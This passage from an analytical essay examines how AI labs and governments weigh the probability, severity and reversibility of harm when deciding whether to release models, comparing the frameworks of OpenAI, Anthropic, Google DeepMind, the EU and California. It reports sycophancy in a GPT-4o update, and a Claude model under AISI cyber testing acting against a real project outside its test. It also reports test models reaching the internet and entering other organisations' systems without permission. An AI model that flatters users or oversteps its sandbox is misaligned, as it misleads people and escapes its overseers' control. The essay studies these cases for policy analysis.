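The split also gives a lab a reason to use a convex harm function without claiming that deaths matter more when they happen together. Suppose a disaster that kills 10 million people has a 0.01% chance of permanently preventing recovery, one that kills a billion has a 5% chance, and the lab counts a permanent loss as equivalent to 100 billion further deaths. The expected harm is then equivalent to 20 million deaths for the smaller disaster and 6 billion for the larger. The larger disaster kills 100 times as many people but does 300 times as much expected harm. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the chance of recovery, which is a factual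 question, and the value of the future, which is partly a moral one.

### Which quantity is best known

The methods inform different parts of the calculation.

| Method | Probability of failure, p | Distribution of severity | Harm function |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident records | Good for common failures | Ordinary sizes only | No |
| Tails fitted to past disasters | Only for disasters in general | Yes, but very uncertain at the far end | No |
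| Forecasts at several levels of severity | Yes, as judgement | Yes, as judgement | No |
| Scenarios and underwriting | Yes, for imagined events | Yes, if underwriters report the tail | No |
| Failure-mode analysis | Separates the steps, without estimates | Separates permanent losses from others | Identifies what it must value |
| The dismal theorem and its replies | No | Shows why data may not reveal the tail | Shows why an upper limit matters |

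Labs know p best, but only for failures common enough to appear in tests or records. Tests of dangerous capabilities can extend this knowledge to some failures that haven't happened yet. The probability of a catastrophe is much less certain, and the far end of the severity distribution is less certain still. Changing Nordhaus's exponent by one standard error raised the chance of the worst decline from one in 3,100 to one in 240.

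Data on more incidents, better forecasts and more scenarios would improve the other two estimates, but they can't fully resolve uncertainty about the harm function, which is partly a moral judgement. With a fat tail, that judgement can change expected harm by more than any plausible improvement in the estimate of p.

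## How labs and governments decide on releases in practice

No AI lab has published a harm function, and few publish estimates of how likely or severe a disaster would be. Instead, labs and governments publish conditions under which a lab should hold a model back. Most of these conditions depend on what the model can do, because a lab can test a model's abilities more easily than it can estimate the probability or severity of a disaster. Recent decisions also show that a lab may need to act well before release, since a model can do harm while still inside the lab.

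### The labs' frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI needs safeguards while still developing it.

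Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses severity to choose which capabilities to watch and uses capability to decide when to hold a model back. Probability matters only through the phrase "sufficiently minimize", which the framework doesn't quantify. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment.

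Irreversibility also helps determine which harms count. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria that a capability must meet to count as dangerous. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI would therefore leave out a severe harm that builds slowly and that people could later repair. Irreversibility here refers to whether people can undo the harm, not whether OpenAI can undo the release.

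OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports. The framework allows this only if OpenAI confirms what the rival has done, announces the change publicly, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. This is a limited version of the argument that a lab should count only the harm it adds. It also moves the baseline, because a rival's recent model can affect how much protection OpenAI requires, even though OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021.

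In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, its highest level, in an unreleased model called Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. The wording puts the burden of proof on the lab, as the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle does, because OpenAI treats a model as dangerous until it can show otherwise. A version of Astra is now one of the strongest public models, so the finding did not lead to a permanent hold.

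Anthropic's policy used to have a clearer trigger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version, from 2023, to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level before adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic replaced that system in February 2026, presenting the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). It also argued in the new policy that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. Tan's model of an AI race describes the same problem.

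Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone. It relies on regular risk reports, some of which outside reviewers examine, and has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. When version 3.0 came out, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under these terms, a lab in second place could have no duty to delay even if the probability and severity of a catastrophe were the same.

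Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer than OpenAI's framework to the expected-harm calculation described earlier. It argues, for example, that expected harm is low from known misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It also assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. But its main claims use words instead of numbers. Two of them are that unknown, severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Suppose one reader takes these phrases to mean 1% and 75%, and another 5% and 55%. The chance that such misalignment exists and that nothing prevents the harm is 0.25% for the first reader and 2.25% for the second, nine times as high.

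Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. Under version 3.0, from 2025, a model that reached one of these levels could go on general release only after a company governance body accepted the case for its safety. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that version 3.0 also added a level for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and widened oversight of models the company uses internally.

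Google DeepMind also recommends levels of security against theft, because theft would amount to an irreversible release. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the stronger security rules in the latest version an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. In version 2.0 of the framework, the company warned that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

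### What governments require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the most direct rule about holding a model back. Labs can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Labs that sign agree to develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must act, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. Each lab sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but must define them in measurable tiers based on capabilities and allow a safety margin. It can add estimates of risk to those tiers.

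The code considers capability, but it also requires labs to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. Labs can express the result as a number, a range or a phrase such as "moderate". The code lists features that can make a risk systemic, including harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse and harm that sets off further harm. The rule about acceptable risk concerns the harm a lab's own model would cause, regardless of what its rivals have released.

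In California's SB 53, the severity line given earlier (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage) applies to a single incident and only to certain causes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to assess the risks of using their models internally. It sets no level of risk above which a lab can't release a model, so each lab's own framework determines when to hold a release. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit the California law and the EU code.

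SB 53 also limits the argument from added harm. A lab doesn't have to count the risk from information that is already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). It can therefore exclude information found in a textbook, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. As with the fixed baseline described earlier, new AI models can't gradually raise the level of risk against which a lab measures added harm.

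Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is mostly about who checks a lab's work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls on dangerous capabilities and misalignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". Reuters reported in December that the companies had until the end of the month to form their safety teams and hire auditors, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

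An auditor can check whether a control works as the lab intended without asking whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A filter designed to block 99% of dangerous requests passes the audit if it does so, whether the other 1% could help someone steal a password or start a pandemic.

| Document | What leads to a hold | What it mainly uses | Rivals' releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | High or Critical capability without adequate safeguards | Capability, chosen for severity | OpenAI may relax safeguards, with conditions |
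| Anthropic's policy | The company's judgement, informed by risk reports | Likelihood and expected harm, in words | Some commitments depend on competitors |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A critical capability level without an accepted safety case | Capability | An earlier version made adoption partly conditional |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk that the lab judges unacceptable | Capability tiers, with estimates of probability and severity | The rule covers the lab's own model |
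| California's SB 53 | The lab's own published framework | Severity, to define which risks count | Other AI models don't lower the risk a lab must count |
| White House accord | No stated level of risk | Checks on the lab's controls | Signatories meet to agree on standards |

### Why a fixed line treats harm as a step

A lab or government that uses a line in deaths or dollars is, in effect, choosing a harm function. If the line is at L and all that matters is whether an outcome passes it, then:

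h(x) = 0 if x is at or below L, and h(x) = 1 if x is above L

If harm is 0 up to severity L and 1 above it, expected harm equals p, the probability that severity is above L. A lab that looks only at p has therefore chosen a harm function that jumps once, at L, and is flat everywhere else.

Suppose harm counts as one if more than 50 people die and zero otherwise. A model certain to cause an accident that kills 50 people then has an expected harm of zero. A model with a 0.1% chance of killing 51 people has an expected harm of 0.001, and so does one with a 0.1% chance of killing five million. Few people would defend these comparisons as moral judgements. California uses its line only to determine which risks a lab must assess, and the lab can give worse outcomes more weight once it has identified them. The comparisons become a problem if the lab also uses the line to decide whether to release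 the model.

The position of the line matters too. An attack that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe under SB 53 but not as severe harm under OpenAI's definition. The two definitions also imply different exchange rates between people and money. SB 53's figures work out to $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 people and its "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, its rate is $100 million per person. Neither rate was probably meant as a valuation, but a lab that applies either definition has to treat the two kinds of loss as equivalent at that rate.

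A lab can approximate any harm function that rises with severity with several fixed thresholds. It gives each threshold a weight equal to the harm added since the one below, multiplies each weight by the probability of passing that threshold, and adds up the results. Suppose the thresholds are 50, 500, 5,000 and 50,000 deaths. If harm is linear in deaths, the top threshold's weight is 900 times the bottom one's. If harm grows with the square of deaths, it is 990,000 times the bottom one's. A lab could keep the convenience of fixed thresholds and still choose how harm grows with severity, but it would need a probability for each threshold.

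### Deriving capability limits from risk limits

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a way to connect risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk is acceptable. For example, a model might not be allowed to raise the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model may be able to do without extra safeguards. They argue that risk thresholds are more principled, because risk is what people care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

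Suppose a lab decides that a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of an attack that kills more than 1,000 people. If 20 groups a year would attempt such an attack with the model's help, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most about 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000. Experts then decide what test result would indicate that much help, and that result becomes the capability threshold. If 200 groups would try, the limit for each group is ten times lower.

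The lab still relies on uncertain estimates, but it makes them once, before it has a finished model and customers waiting. Other people can also dispute each estimate separately. However, the threshold can go out of date. If the number of groups rises, or a safeguard turns out to be easy to remove, a model could pass the same capability test and carry much more risk. The example also limits the probability that harm exceeds a single level, so it treats harm as a step function. A lab that thinks harm is convex could set stricter risk thresholds for larger attacks, then use the lowest of the resulting capability thresholds.

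Labs have adopted only part of this proposal. OpenAI derives capability levels from a stated level of severity, but its framework has no matching limit on probability. The EU code allows labs to combine capability tiers with risk estimates. Anterola and colleagues' method, described earlier, also works back from a limit on expected harm. Koessler and her co-authors also think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, but both the EU code and SB 53 leave most of that decision to the labs.

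### Releases that labs could and could not undo

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, which is often cited as an example of caution. It published the weights at each stage, so it could not reverse a release, only decide whether to make the next one. That choice became less useful in August 2019, when two graduate students published their own model of the same size as the largest version, which OpenAI was still withholding. OpenAI released that version in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. If the largest model had been dangerous, withholding it would have protected the public for only about six months, until the students published theirs.

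OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 was much easier to undo. The update made the model sycophantic, so it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the results of its standard tests and small user trials had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The withdrawal took about a day.

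This was learning by release, which was possible because OpenAI hosted the model. But withdrawing a release doesn't necessarily undo the harm it has caused. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If the update had led one in a million of them to do something they couldn't take back, restoring the old version would not have helped those 500 people. OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over problems like this even when the numerical results look good. A lab that relies on withdrawing bad updates needs such a rule, because a release can reach more people in its first few days than any trial.

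Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, giving access only to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic could end any partner's access, and withdrawing the model if it proved more dangerous than expected would have affected a few dozen organisations instead of millions of users.

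About two months later, Anthropic released a model of similar ability to everyone as Fable 5, with safeguards. The restriction therefore mainly delayed access rather than preventing it. How useful the delay was depends on how many serious flaws defenders fixed in those two months, compared with how many attackers would have found.

Moonshot, a Chinese lab, faced a harder problem with Kimi K3.1 Pro because it planned to publish the weights. Safeguards that run on a lab's own servers don't protect a downloaded copy, so Moonshot tried to make the model itself less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal prevented about a sixth of what would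 have been a 57.5-point increase. Moonshot launched the model on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, which left 12 days to learn from hosted use before the release became irreversible.

Whether the reduction was enough depends on how damage grows with the model's skill, which a test score alone can't show. The reduction achieved little if attackers can do most of the possible damage with a model that scores 60%. But if the worst attacks need a model that scores 85%, it may have prevented them, at least until someone trains the missing skills back into a copy.

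| Decision | Could the lab undo the release? | Main harm that would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, in stages (2019) | No, but it could stop before the next stage | Misuse of copies |
| GPT-4o update (2025) | Yes, in about a day | Acts that users had already taken |
| Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations (2026) | Yes, by ending access | Attacks that somebody had already carried out |
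| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with less cyberattack material (2026) | Not after 4 November | Misuse of copies, including retrained ones |

Moonshot made the least reversible of the four decisions with one of the most capable models, while OpenAI was slowest with a model that now looks harmless. Neither lab necessarily misjudged the harm. Moonshot may have expected similar models to be public soon anyway, and OpenAI had much less experience to go on in 2019.

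### Keeping a model inside the lab

In November 2026, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating what to do about unreleased models. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at both labs no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarises three options staff were discussing: keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

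Limiting a model to internal use can be the worst option, even though it looks like a cautious compromise. A lab's own staff may give the model access to valuable code, computing power and the training of its successor. In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that some kinds of misalignment are more likely to cause catastrophic harm through the company's own use of its models than through customers' use.

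Suppose internal use of a model has a benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.7, and releasing it to customers would add a benefit of 0.5 and an expected harm of 0.3. Internal use alone is worth −0.3, and internal use with release is worth −0.1. A lab that compared only these two options would release the model, but not using it is worth 0, which is better than either. A lab that kept the model internal just to avoid the harm from customers' use would end up with the worst of the three options.

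Tests can also affect people outside the lab. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing a Claude model's cyber abilities when the model acted against a real software project outside the test. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. The model had internet access during the test, and its cyber safeguards were switched off. According to Mascellino, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents.

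The models of waiting described earlier assume that learning before release does no harm. In the example with an 8% chance that a model is harmful, waiting for a perfect test is worth 0.92 and publishing now is worth 0.40. If the test itself has an expected harm above 0.52, it is no longer worth waiting for. Most tests are probably far safer than that, and a lab can make them safer still by cutting off the model's internet access. But this can make a test less realistic, so a lab may have to accept more risk to learn more.

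A lab may have to pause before release if danger begins before then. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay would last at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

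Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The added staff make the delay more useful than waiting alone, because a delay's quasi-option value depends on how much the lab learns during it. The condition for ending the delay is less clear. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which leaves Anthropic to judge what counts as satisfactory.

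In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reasons mainly about probability, arguing that developers can change the chance of disaster through training, safeguards and a willingness to hold models back. This is a good reason not to treat that chance as fixed when comparing release with delay. If a failure would do 100 times as much harm as a year's use does good, a six-week delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of failure by about 0.12 percentage points. But the figure of 100 needs justification, because a lab that used 1,000 would need a reduction of only 0.012 points.

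Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. He objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small. If the lowest achievable p is still too high for the possible harm, careful work isn't enough and the lab shouldn't build the model. Amodei accepts this in principle, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

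### Slowing down with rivals

Lotz quotes Amodei as calling a six-week delay "very substantial", since leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence of how much a lab loses by delaying, but it gives some reason to doubt that the loss is always large.

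Amodei also suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. A new model is presumably no less dangerous when the wait is voluntary, so the shorter period probably reflects how much ground Anthropic is willing to lose to competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes the company's plan for a wider policy on the pace of research, in addition to its rules on dangerous releases.

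Labs that want to slow down together may run into antitrust law. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its questions opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

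The dispute matters because a pause is worth more to each lab if it knows that the others are pausing too. But an agreement to delay products can hurt customers just as an agreement to raise prices can, so courts are suspicious of both. Guidance could, for example, allow labs to share test results and security measures but not launch dates. That would help labs estimate p, but it wouldn't assure them of each other's timing, which they need for mutual restraint to be stable. A government rule that applied to every lab could provide that assurance without an agreement between them.

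### What public documents cannot reveal

An outsider can't work out a lab's harm function from its decisions. Suppose labs follow the simple rule of releasing a model when the probability of failure, p, is below B/(B + L). A lab that believes p is 10% and the loss is ten times the benefit will hold the model back, and so will a lab that believes p is 2% and the loss is 60 times the benefit. They make the same decision even though the first lab thinks failure is more likely and the second thinks it would be worse. A third lab might hold back the same model because it is short of computing power or wants to sell it later at a higher price.

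Release decisions are just as ambiguous. OpenAI might release a model because its tests lowered p, because its safeguards reduced severity, or because a rival was about to release a similar one. Its framework would require it to announce that it had relaxed its safeguards in response to a rival, but not to disclose how much competition affected a decision that met the usual standard.

Labs have good reasons to keep some of their reasoning private. Anthropic removed parts of its August risk report before publishing it, and a detailed account of how a model could help with an attack might itself be dangerous. But a lab could publish the figures that would reveal most about the harm function without giving instructions for an attack: its estimated probabilities of harm above several levels of severity, the weight it gave to each, and the lowest probability that would have changed its decision.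 Outsiders could then tell whether a disagreement was about the evidence or about how much worse a large disaster is than a small one.
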